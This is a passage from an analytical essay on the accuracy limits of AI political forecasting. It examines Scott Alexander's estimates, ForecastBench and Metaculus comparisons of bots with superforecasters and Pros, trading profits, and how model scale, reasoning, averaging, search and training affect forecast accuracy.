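For the lowest estimate, Alexander assumes that the best AI would improve on the best people as much as prediction markets improved on simple formulas in the study by Goel and colleagues. He converts that improvement into a Brier score and then into points on his scale, and gets 56. For the middle estimate, he assumes that AI would beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals. If the team's own record is taken at face value, Samotsvety scores 50, which is 15 points ahead of the professionals, so AI would score 65.

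The highest estimate is based on an analogy with chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough for the human to win. Today's programs can give top players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three. He estimates that three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He says the limit is around 85 if the best forecasters fall short of perfection by three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

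To show what these scores would mean, he imagines a prediction market at 50%, dominated by traders somewhere between the professionals and Samotsvety in skill, on an event that does in fact happen. On average, the best possible AI would give the event this probability:

| Assumed lead over the best people | Maximum score | Average probability for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| Markets over simple formulas | 56 | 54% |
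| Samotsvety over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs over people | 85 | 62% |

Alexander doesn't give a formula for this step, but we can reproduce his answers by placing the market at 42.5, halfway between the professionals and Samotsvety, and multiplying 50% by e^(L/200), where L is the AI's lead.

An average move from 50% to 54% reflects larger moves on individual questions. A calibrated AI might look at many markets priced at 50% and forecast 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group and 36% from the second, so the AI's average probability for them is 54%, although it disagreed with the market by 14 points every time. Its expected Brier score is 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25, an improvement of 0.02. The same reasoning gives improvements of 0.03 for Alexander's middle estimate and 0.06 for his highest. In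 Karvetski's comparison, the superforecasters' aggregate led the open website's by 0.025, so Alexander's lowest estimate would be a slightly smaller lead and his highest more than twice as large. The gains would be smaller for questions on which the market was already close to 0% or 100%.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

Alexander admits that this is "napkin-math", that some of his reference points are guesses, and that he relied increasingly on AI for the calculations. The scale is also logarithmic, so a point represents different amounts of progress at different places on it. The AI forecasters' positions come from Dan Schwarz, the chief executive of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts. Alexander discloses this conflict of interest and says that Schwarz worked from public information.

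The estimates depend most on Samotsvety's score. Alexander describes the team's page about its own record as something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 would be more realistic than 50. At 40, the team is only 5 points ahead of the professionals, and the middle estimate falls from 65 to 45, below what the team already claims for itself. The chess estimate, which adds three times the team's lead to its score, falls further, from 95 to 55. Alexander reports 85 for the chess estimate, so he must have rounded or mixed his figures somewhere.

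Some of Alexander's readers objected that chess suits AI unusually well, because a program can train by playing itself millions of times. He answers that how AI learned the game doesn't matter, because he is using chess only to ask how close the best people get to perfect play. His answer is reasonable, but chess also involves no chance or hidden information, so the whole gap between a grandmaster and a program comes from the grandmaster's worse reasoning about a position both can see. By contrast, a forecaster who misses a coup may have reasoned perfectly about everything she could have known. The chess record shows that the best people in a field can be far from the limit without realising it, but we can't infer from it how much a similar advantage in reasoning would improve political forecasts.

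A more basic problem with using past gains to bound future ones is that they don't show how much error remains. Prediction markets beat simple formulas by some amount, and Samotsvety may beat other professionals by some amount, but the next gain could be half as large, or there could be five more of the same size. Alexander presents the resulting scores as maxima, but they are guesses about the size of one more gain. He partly concedes this when he says the true figure could be completely different if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies.

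Alexander has a better argument that doesn't depend on the scale. Political questions vary in how much of their uncertainty is due to chance. His example is whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who really understood both AI and economics would know whether the technology could get that far and whether cheap machine labour would replace workers or make them more useful. In his view, such a person could know almost everything there is to know about the answer. That may be too optimistic, because the answer also depends on 25 years of laws and elections. But if some questions are hard mainly because nobody understands the subject well enough, better reasoning could improve those forecasts a lot, even if it hardly helped with questions that depend more on chance, such as the next confidence vote.

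### Why the limit might not be at the human level

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and includes Alexander, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It argues that there is no single human level, because the best forecaster in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Better tools then raise the record again. The group says Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. It adds that evolution never selected people for accurate probability forecasts.

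This is a good argument against putting the limit exactly at the level of today's best people. It is much weaker evidence that the limit is far away, since sprinters also keep breaking records, but only by hundredths of a second. The AI Futures Project also concedes that the room for improvement in forecasting "may not be very much", and that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. Since Narayanan and Kapoor claim only that people are *near* the limit, the two sides are closer on forecasting than the titles of their essays suggest.

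Schwarz is more confident. In The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he says he thinks there is "quite a lot of room" above the best human forecasters, because the world contains patterns too detailed for a human mind to notice. He admits that he has no evidence for this and that human superforecasters tend to disagree. They think they are already fairly close to optimal and that any improvement on them will be tiny. Both sides have a commercial or reputational interest in the answer.

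Schwarz expects that over the next year, some AI forecasts will prove very accurate even though people can't follow their reasoning. If none do, that could count against him. So far, he finds that AI forecasters reason much as people do, often from what happened the last ten times a similar situation arose. In a comparison by his company, a research agent built on a leading model still missed political motives that a human expert would see, such as a president's need to pass a bill before a summit to save face.

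Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future (2026) that he used to think forecasting depended on a feel for how things usually go, which people acquire by living and language models lack. He now suspects that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. In half an hour, an AI system can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents from Ethiopia's electoral board, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

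De Neufville also argues that AI forecasters can't be near their ceiling while they have flaws that should be easy to fix, such as failing to open some web pages. That is probably true, but an AI forecaster without those flaws could still only match the best people. His examples from Ethiopia and the Vatican are more useful because they show a machine collecting information that most human forecasters would never have read. Averaging people's forecasts can't remove the error that comes from missing such information.

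### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that perfect forecasts are impossible and that people could do at least slightly better. They disagree partly about the present record. Schwarz believes AI forecasters have already reached the level of expert teams, though he says no single piece of evidence is very credible on its own. Good Judgment replies that the superforecasts on ForecastBench are two years old and that today's AI systems are answering different questions.

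They also disagree about how much forecasts would improve with more computation and information. A system that reads everything should keep improving if most of the useful evidence is public and people don't have time to read it, but it should soon stop improving if a few obvious facts provide most of the predictive information, as in football.

Chaos, the growth of tiny differences into large ones, could limit how accurate forecasts can be, however much the forecaster reads. Schwarz accepts that not even a god could forecast the exact weather in one cubic metre of air three weeks ahead. He and Daniel Reeves disagree about how much of politics is chaotic in the same way.

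Political events are hard to forecast in a way the weather isn't, because an officer planning a coup hides his plans and may change them if he learns that somebody has forecast the coup. A superintelligence could read every public document in his country and still not know what he has decided, unless his preparations leave traces it can find.

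## How AI forecasters compare with human aggregates

AI forecasters have overtaken the general public. The median member of the public once ranked second on ForecastBench, behind the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It is harder to say whether AI forecasters have caught up with the best human aggregates, because the answer depends on how the people worked, which questions they answered, and whether the AI forecaster saw a market price first.

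### How ForecastBench works

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis posted on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's forum, gives the most detailed outside account of ForecastBench's scoring. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) takes from Metaculus, Polymarket and two similar sites. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's records of armed conflict and protest. Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

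The human standard is the median forecasts of 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions on 21 July 2024. AI systems have answered new rounds ever since. Because the humans and AI systems have answered different questions, FRI adjusts their scores for difficulty.

The difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster's adjusted score is her Brier score minus the market's. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance that the president of country X will leave office, a forecaster says 70%, and he leaves. The market's Brier score is 0.16 and hers is 0.09. Her adjusted score is therefore −0.07, and a negative score means her forecast was more accurate than the market's.

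On the 57 resolved market questions that the superforecasters answered, their median scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, which gives an adjusted score of −0.017. FRI converts an adjusted score s to the leaderboard's Brier Index with the formula 100 × (1 − √(s + C)), where C is the average difficulty of all market questions. In August 2026, C was 0.077 and the superforecasters' index was 75.6.

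In April, the same forecasts had earned them 80.3. The score changed because C rose by 37% as harder questions joined the pool. Index scores from different dates therefore can't be compared, although the rankings on any one date can. The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, so the superforecasters' 57 market questions count for as much as their 521 dataset questions.

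### The claim of parity

On 16 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Cassi AI's system led, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and seventeen newer entries now ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. FRI considered Cassi's result on market questions more significant. Its system had also moved ahead on these, which often require judgement about one-off events.

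FRI tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before claiming a difference.

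A test can also fail to find a difference because it has too little data. On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted score at −0.022 and the superforecasters' at −0.017, each with an uncertainty of about ±0.017. Together, these uncertainties mean the true gap could plausibly be anything from a 0.03 lead for Cassi to a 0.02 lead for the superforecasters. "Parity" on these questions is therefore consistent with a gap about as wide as the one Karvetski found between superforecasters and an open crowd.

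FRI lists similar caveats, noting that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts age and that the results may shift as more questions resolve.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial stake in the comparison. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, appeared eight days after FRI's announcement. *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news arrives. In an earlier post, Good Judgment had said that they faced many questions under severe time pressure. About eight people answered each question, compared with 16 or more on even Good Judgment's simplest paid projects.

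This is its strongest objection. The median forecast of eight hurried people is a weak human aggregate, and the IARPA tournament showed that superforecasters do better in teams. But nobody knows how much better a well-run team would have done on these questions, and Good Judgment doesn't offer an estimate.

It also objects to the questions. FRI's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can answer either one largely from a database, much like a dataset question. AI developers also now know exactly where the dataset questions come from, which the superforecasters in 2024 did not.

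Another concern is the number of attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who pointed out that, with AI systems taking the test every two weeks, one will eventually pass by chance. Something like this may have happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, three of them had fallen back below them. Luck explains July's results less well, because systems from several companies had reached about the same level.

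The last objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. FRI found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that it repeated the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test in which an AI forecaster matched but did not beat the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The system's explanations showed it had relied heavily on market prices.

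Good Judgment says that superforecasters, by contrast, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 93% for an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.005. We would need many such decisions to tell whether superforecasters have better judgement or just give more extreme probabilities.

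FRI has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until its results are in, every comparison with superforecasters on ForecastBench uses their forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment worries that a new round run in the same way will only produce another set of human forecasts that goes out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest in which both sides update their forecasts on questions chosen by governments and companies.

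### Matching superforecasters and beating the market

Dominus used FRI's public data to work out how much information AI systems add to the market price. The data cover 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Of the 527 entries with enough of these questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests.

The correction matters because some entries will seem to beat the market by luck. With an ordinary 95% interval, a forecaster with no real advantage will do so 2.5% of the time. About 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, so if none of them had a real advantage, we would still expect about two to seem to beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median were the only two that did.

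Their uncorrected p-values are 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that quoting them is fair because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis began. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled out its system for topping a ranking based on much of the same data.

The adjusted scores in this test use the market price on the day forecasts were due, which reflects ten more days of news than the price in the prompts. Dominus describes it as the price forecasters "were shown", which isn't quite right. The later price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the earlier one, so some of the 442 may have done about as well as the price they saw. FRI told Dominus that the later price is the right comparison because these systems have tools that could look it up.

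A second count in the analysis avoids the problem. Submitting the price given in the prompt as the forecast would score about 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better than that. FRI's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than guessing 50% every time. With the price, they scored 68.1, which is still lower than the score for copying it.

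This is why matching superforecasters and beating the market are different achievements. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and their index was only 4.7 points above what copying it would have earned. An AI forecaster could therefore come close to them by copying the price, without knowing anything about politics. To beat the market, it has to know something the traders don't, or weigh what they know better. A market price is a human aggregate, so beating it is the more direct test of whether AI can improve on pooled human forecasts.

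Even so, the failure to beat the market is weak evidence that nobody could. Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. If a market correctly prices an event at 3%, the irreducible error is about 0.03, and no strategy is better than copying the market price. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. A test using only questions priced near 50% would give a skilled forecaster more chance to show an advantage.

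### Contests between teams on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of ForecastBench's problems. It gives the same questions to AI forecasters, which it calls bots, and to ten "Pros", people it selects for their track records on the site. In spring 2026, the two groups had 99 questions in common. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

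Metaculus then combined the ten Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for ten leading bots. It chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. The score is 100 times the bot team's lead in logarithmic score, so a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
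| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which Ben Wilson of Metaculus published in December 2026. The table's interval for that result is calculated from his p-value of 0.935.

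If the Pros gave an outcome a 60% chance, a bot team scoring −20.03 would typically have given it 49%, and one scoring −1.25 about 59%, with the interval for that season running from 57% to 61%. The bots went from far behind the Pros to nearly level with them in about a year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros by the middle of 2027, but it based this on ordinary language models with a standard prompt, without the elaborate research procedures of the best bots.

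The Pros still had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win a question, a split that lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The average scores were close because the bots won by larger margins on the questions they won. This suggests that the bots may not yet forecast quite like the Pros.

Nine of the ten Pros also beat every individual bot in the spring. The team scores were closer because averaging helped the bots, which worked separately, more than it helped the Pros, who had already shared what they knew. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The individual ranking also uses total points, which lowers the rank of bots that skipped questions. One of Preseen's bots had a higher average than six of the ten Pros but ranked below all of them because it answered only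 71 of the 99 questions.

By the summer, only four Pros beat every bot. The bot team's score hardly moved, and Wilson found no significant change since the spring. These two seasons are the best evidence so far that AI forecasters can match a human aggregate whose members share what they know. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect these results if AI had reached the limit, but their critics would expect the same results if AI were passing the human level and still improving. The seasons are too close together, and the uncertainty intervals too wide, to tell which is happening.

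### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest that anyone can enter. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system built by Preseen came third. In the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI forecasters came first, second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reports that it was the first Cup an AI had won. Metaculus users had put the chance of this at 15% when Scott Alexander wrote about it in July.

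The winner was a bot that Jeffrey Liang says he built in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It finished ahead of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The questions included whether a US state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and how much a barrel of Brent crude would cost.

A Cup has only about fifty questions, which is too few to rank good forecasters reliably. The spring contest between Pros and bots shows roughly how much luck can affect scores. Over its 99 questions, the 95% interval for a Pro's average score extended about six to eight points either side of that average. With half as many questions, it would extend about nine to eleven points, yet the best and worst of the ten Pros were less than seven points apart. The winner of a contest with hundreds of entrants is therefore very likely to have benefited from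 luck as well as skill.

The changes in ranking between seasons fit this. Midway through the summer Cup, Astral Codex Ten reported that only two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. A Preseen system that had done well in the spring was 40th.

AI's three places in the top five are stronger evidence of skill than its first place, because three separate systems are less likely to have all been lucky. Liang's bot was also leading a separate Metaculus contest for AI forecasters when the Cup ended. AI had already been doing well in larger contests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* lists a bot in ninth place among the 2,975 entrants in the blog's 2025 contest.

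The strongest human forecasters don't necessarily enter the Cup, so these results don't show that AI beat them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future, Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### Trading profits

Some AI forecasting companies offer their trading profits as evidence. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. It also told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25%.

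Profits like these are in one way better evidence of forecasting skill than a leaderboard rank, because the trader has to beat a price that other people are backing with money. But a trader can also beat the price by being faster. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the president of country X leaves office costs 60 cents, and a court ruling comes out that any reader would agree raises the chance to 65%. A program that reads the ruling within a minute can buy at 60 cents and sell at 65 once other traders have read it, making about 8% with no better judgement than theirs.

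Small gains compound quickly if the money can go straight into another bet. It takes about 224 gains of 5% in a row to turn $35 into $1.94 million, or roughly one a day for seven months. No real trader wins every time, but a very large return doesn't require exceptional forecasts. Alexander similarly points out that a person may spend hours finding one mispriced market, while an AI system can bet on hundreds a week. When he asked Preseen's founder whether he could repeat his return, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi.

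Traders can also choose their bets. A system on ForecastBench has to answer nearly every question, including ones the market has almost settled, and most systems are less accurate than the market price overall. The same system could make money by betting only on the few prices that look badly wrong. The profits are therefore consistent with Dominus's results, because a trader can beat a market for a short time on selected questions without having better forecasts on most questions.

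There is also a selection effect, since traders who lost their $35 don't get written about. FutureSearch's 6% is small enough to be luck, and its claim about the stock market is self-reported. A long record of published, timestamped forecasts would be better evidence of judgement, if they still beat the market price after traders had had a day to react to the news. Such a record may soon be hard to build, because the market price would no longer be a human aggregate if AI systems dominated the prediction markets. Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that they soon will.

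### How many of the questions are political

Neither Metaculus's spring report nor Dominus's analysis gives the share of questions that are political. Metaculus lists politics, geopolitics and elections as three of the 17 categories in its spring contest. Only one of ForecastBench's five sources of dataset questions, ACLED, deals mainly with political events. The others mostly supply economic and financial figures or facts from Wikipedia. The Cup has included questions about a US attack on Iran and an election in Nepal, but its ranking combines them with its other questions. A system could therefore do well in all these contests and still be mediocre at forecasting coups.

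There is slight evidence that AI forecasters are weaker on politics. In the spring contest, the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 3.47 on questions with numerical answers, such as the price of petrol. Most questions about wars and the fall of leaders are yes-or-no questions. But these scores come from 63 yes-or-no questions and 27 numerical ones on many subjects, and Metaculus warns against reading much into them. Alexander's best guess in July was that AI was very slightly better than the best people at forecasting finance and very slightly worse at everything else. He later wrote, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters "now equal or beat" top human performance on standard questions. The contests are much better evidence that they equal it than that they beat it.

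The contests also leave out long-range forecasts. The Cup's forecasts extend about four months ahead, and the questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved by May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.

Governments often want a conditional forecast, such as how likely a coup would be if a country's president dismissed the head of the army. In a 2025 FRI test, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI researchers told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

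The researchers are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players run rival civilizations. They can save a game, change one decision and play on from the same position as often as they like. They can then see how often each outcome follows and compare the AI's probabilities with the true ones, which nobody can do for a real coup.

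## What more computation and more information have bought

Developers can improve an AI forecaster with a stronger language model, more reasoning on each question, more forecasts to average, better information, or training on past questions with known answers. A superintelligence would probably have far more of all these than today's AI forecasters. The gains so far don't reveal how accurate it would be, but they help show which kinds of improvement could continue and which have nearly run out.

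### Stronger language models

ForecastBench has a long record of how language models improve when they get a standard prompt and no news. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compare OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. GPT-4 had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.131, GPT-4.5 had 0.101, and the superforecasters had 0.081. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

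These models were given market prices, so their scores partly reflect copying those prices. On market questions, models without the prices improved by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 for models with them. The higher figure is a better guide to progress in the models' own forecasting, although the models without prices also had more room to improve.

AI systems caught up with the superforecasters at about the projected time. The trend line for dataset questions projected parity in June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI reached it in May. For market questions, the projected date was March, and an AI system first ranked above the superforecasters that summer. So there is no sign that progress slowed as AI approached the human level. But this evidence is weak, because the systems that caught up had search tools and elaborate research procedures, which could have hidden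 a slowdown in the underlying models.

The improvement of 0.016 a year has to slow eventually, because at that rate an AI forecaster that matched the superforecasters in late 2026 would have perfect foresight about five years later. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right that people are near the limit if scores level off at around 0.07, but wrong if scores level off at 0.04. Bastani and colleagues warned that the last stretch before the human level might be the hardest.

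On Metaculus, ordinary models with a standard prompt have gained about 0.9 points a month on the site's logarithmic scale. In autumn 2025, the best five bots with their own research procedures beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points, or roughly nine months of progress at that rate. Astral Codex Ten estimated in November 2026 that the specialised systems' lead had shrunk to about six months. If that is right, newer models now do some of the work that developers used to have to build extra systems for.

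The Metaculus contests between teams can't yet show whether improvement is slowing. At 0.9 points a month, the bot team should have gained three or four points between spring and summer 2026. It gained one, but its results are too uncertain to distinguish that from the expected gain.

### What extra training compute buys

Larger training runs seem to produce better forecasters. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the first ForecastBench results, from 2024, a model's accuracy correlated strongly with the estimated computation used to train it. Accuracy also correlated strongly with a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Brier scores improved from above 0.2 for early models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, newer models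 also had better training data and methods, so we can't infer the effect of computation alone from these correlations.

*Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over time. This task is related to forecasting political events but is not the same. Differences in general ability, as measured by standard benchmarks, accounted for about 60% of the variation in performance. The best model tested, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. The fitted trend implied that another five percentage points of accuracy would take over 1,000 times as much training computation, and that accuracy would never rise above 77%.

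I would be wrong to carry those numbers over to coups and wars.

The estimate covers only the initial training on text, not what long reasoning and search can add. It still suggests that larger training runs alone could be a very expensive way to improve forecasts.

### More reasoning on each question

Metaculus tested the effect of longer reasoning in its spring 2026 contest. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) compares eight pairs of bots. The bots in each pair used the same language model and prompt, but one was set to reason for longer, and it did better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, the longer-reasoning bot scored 11.3 and the other 4.6. The gaps were smaller with GPT-5.2 (8.6 against 6.5) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (8.9 against 6.2).

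If longer reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs weren't fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions, but the result is still fairly convincing. In the GPT-5.1 pair, if the bot with less reasoning gave an outcome a 60% chance, the bot with more reasoning would typically have given it about 64%. At Metaculus's rate of 0.9 points a month, the three gaps equal between two and eight months of progress in language models.

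Comparing two settings doesn't show how quickly the benefit shrinks as reasoning gets longer. The amounts of computation are also tiny. In a Metaculus survey from autumn 2025, the 15 most successful bot makers spent about $1.40 on each question, while the less successful half of the prizewinners spent about $0.50. A government worried about a coup could easily spend thousands of times as much on one question, and these contests don't test how much that would improve the forecast. But more reasoning can't replace missing evidence. The newspaper reader who knew nothing of the coalition partners' plans would have had an expected score of 0.25 however long she thought.

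### More forecasts combined

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), Alur, Stadie and colleagues describe a system they built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten copies of a language model research a question separately, and each gives a probability. Another copy, the supervisor, looks for disagreements among them, searches for evidence that might settle those disagreements, and may then revise the average of the ten probabilities. Finally, the system extremizes the result, moving it further from 50%.

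On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, a single forecast scored 0.118 and the average of ten scored 0.114. On a larger set of questions, averaging five forecasts was much better than using one, but averaging 15 was only slightly better than averaging five.

Correlated errors explain why the benefit fades so quickly. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. The sum of their errors contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average's error:

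s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term disappears, but the variance never falls below rs². If s² is 1, averaging has these effects:

| Forecasters averaged | Variance if r = 0 | Variance if r = 0.3 | Variance if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Averaging ten forecasts removes 90% of the variance that averaging any number of them could remove, however correlated their errors are. AI forecasters' errors are probably highly correlated, because the bots read much of the same news and often share a language model. Nine of the ten most successful outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey used GPT-5.4.

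Under the formula, accuracy levels off as a team grows, but on Metaculus it fell. In the spring contest, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. In the summer contest, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far behind the team of the ten best. The formula assumes that all members are equally skilled, but Metaculus added bots in order of rank, so each new member tended to be weaker than the last. Many weak bots can then outvote the good ones, especially if the weak ones all make the same mistake.

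Finding forecasters who make different mistakes would help more than adding similar ones. In the table, going from ten forecasters to 100 lowers the variance from 0.64 to 0.60 when r is 0.6, but ten forecasters with an r of 0.3 have a variance of 0.37. The most successful open-source bot in the spring contest included xAI's Grok partly for this reason. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the best systems combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer. But models from different companies may still miss the same facts.

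Having a language model judge the ten forecasts didn't help on its own. Alur and colleagues found that a model scored 0.119 when told to pick the best of the ten, and 0.117 when it read all ten and wrote its own forecast. Both scores were worse than the plain average's, and the model's written reasoning showed that it often gave too much weight to outliers. Only the supervisor that could run new searches beat the average, with a score of 0.1125. This suggests that checking facts helped more than further reasoning about the same forecasts.

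Averaging also can't remove a bias that every copy of the model shares. Alur and colleagues found that language models stay too close to 50%, even when the evidence is strong. Their correction amounts to extremizing with an exponent of √3, which turns 60% into 67%. It lowered the average's Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108, a larger gain than averaging had brought. The correction needs almost no computation, but a bias can be corrected only once, and people can apply the same correction to a human aggregate.

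### Better information

Metaculus found no clear difference between search providers. In the spring, eleven bots used the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research set-ups. The best two averaged 3.5 and 3.2 points, and the leader's 95% interval ran from −2.0 to 9.0. With intervals that wide, the comparison could easily miss a gap of several points. Still, we would expect small differences if most search tools lead to the same public news.

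Whether a system can search at all matters much more. Alur and colleagues tested their system with and without search, and with and without the market price, on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets. The search was "agentic", meaning that the model chose its own queries and used what it found to decide what to look up next. The Brier scores were:

| | Without market price | With market price |
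|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

The market price alone scored 0.096. Search improved the forecasts by more than twice as much as the price did, and the system did best with both. With only 76 questions, the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Search helped far more in a live test on 64 markets that closed in August 2025. The system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is much worse than forecasting 50% every time. The age of the model's training data probably explains much of the difference. The training data for OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, ended in May 2024. It was two months old for ForecastBench's July 2024 questions, but more than a year old by August 2025. A model relying on data that old could make confident but wrong forecasts about what a president would do next, because the data ended before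 he lost office.

ForecastBench's baseline models, which have no access to news, depend heavily on the market price. Dominus compared 2,916 pairs of forecasts in which the same model answered the same question with and without the price. Seeing the price raised the median score by nearly 16 points on the Brier Index and helped in 29 of 30 runs. Most of the current knowledge behind the better forecasts therefore came from the traders. The models' scores with the price are weak evidence of how well they would forecast a coup in a country that no market covers.

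However, an AI forecaster with search can improve on a market's forecast when the two are averaged. Alur and colleagues collected 322 questions about politics, economics and technology from an actively traded prediction market, and had their system forecast each one on five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126. A weighted average, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, scored 0.106, which is 0.005 better than the market alone. That gain is only a fifth of the gap between Karvetski's superforecasters and his open crowd, but it suggests that the system found evidence the traders missed or made different mistakes.

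Some companies are now looking for information beyond the public news. The Hindustan Times reports that Mantic gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score pundits on their track records to decide which ones to use. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much either approach helps. Still, the case for very large improvements depends more on new information like this than on another search engine for the same articles.

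### Training on past questions

Researchers can also train a language model specifically to forecast. They give it a question whose outcome they know, along with information from before the event, and have it produce several chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability. They score each probability against the outcome, often with the Brier score, and adjust the model to make the better-scoring reasoning more likely.

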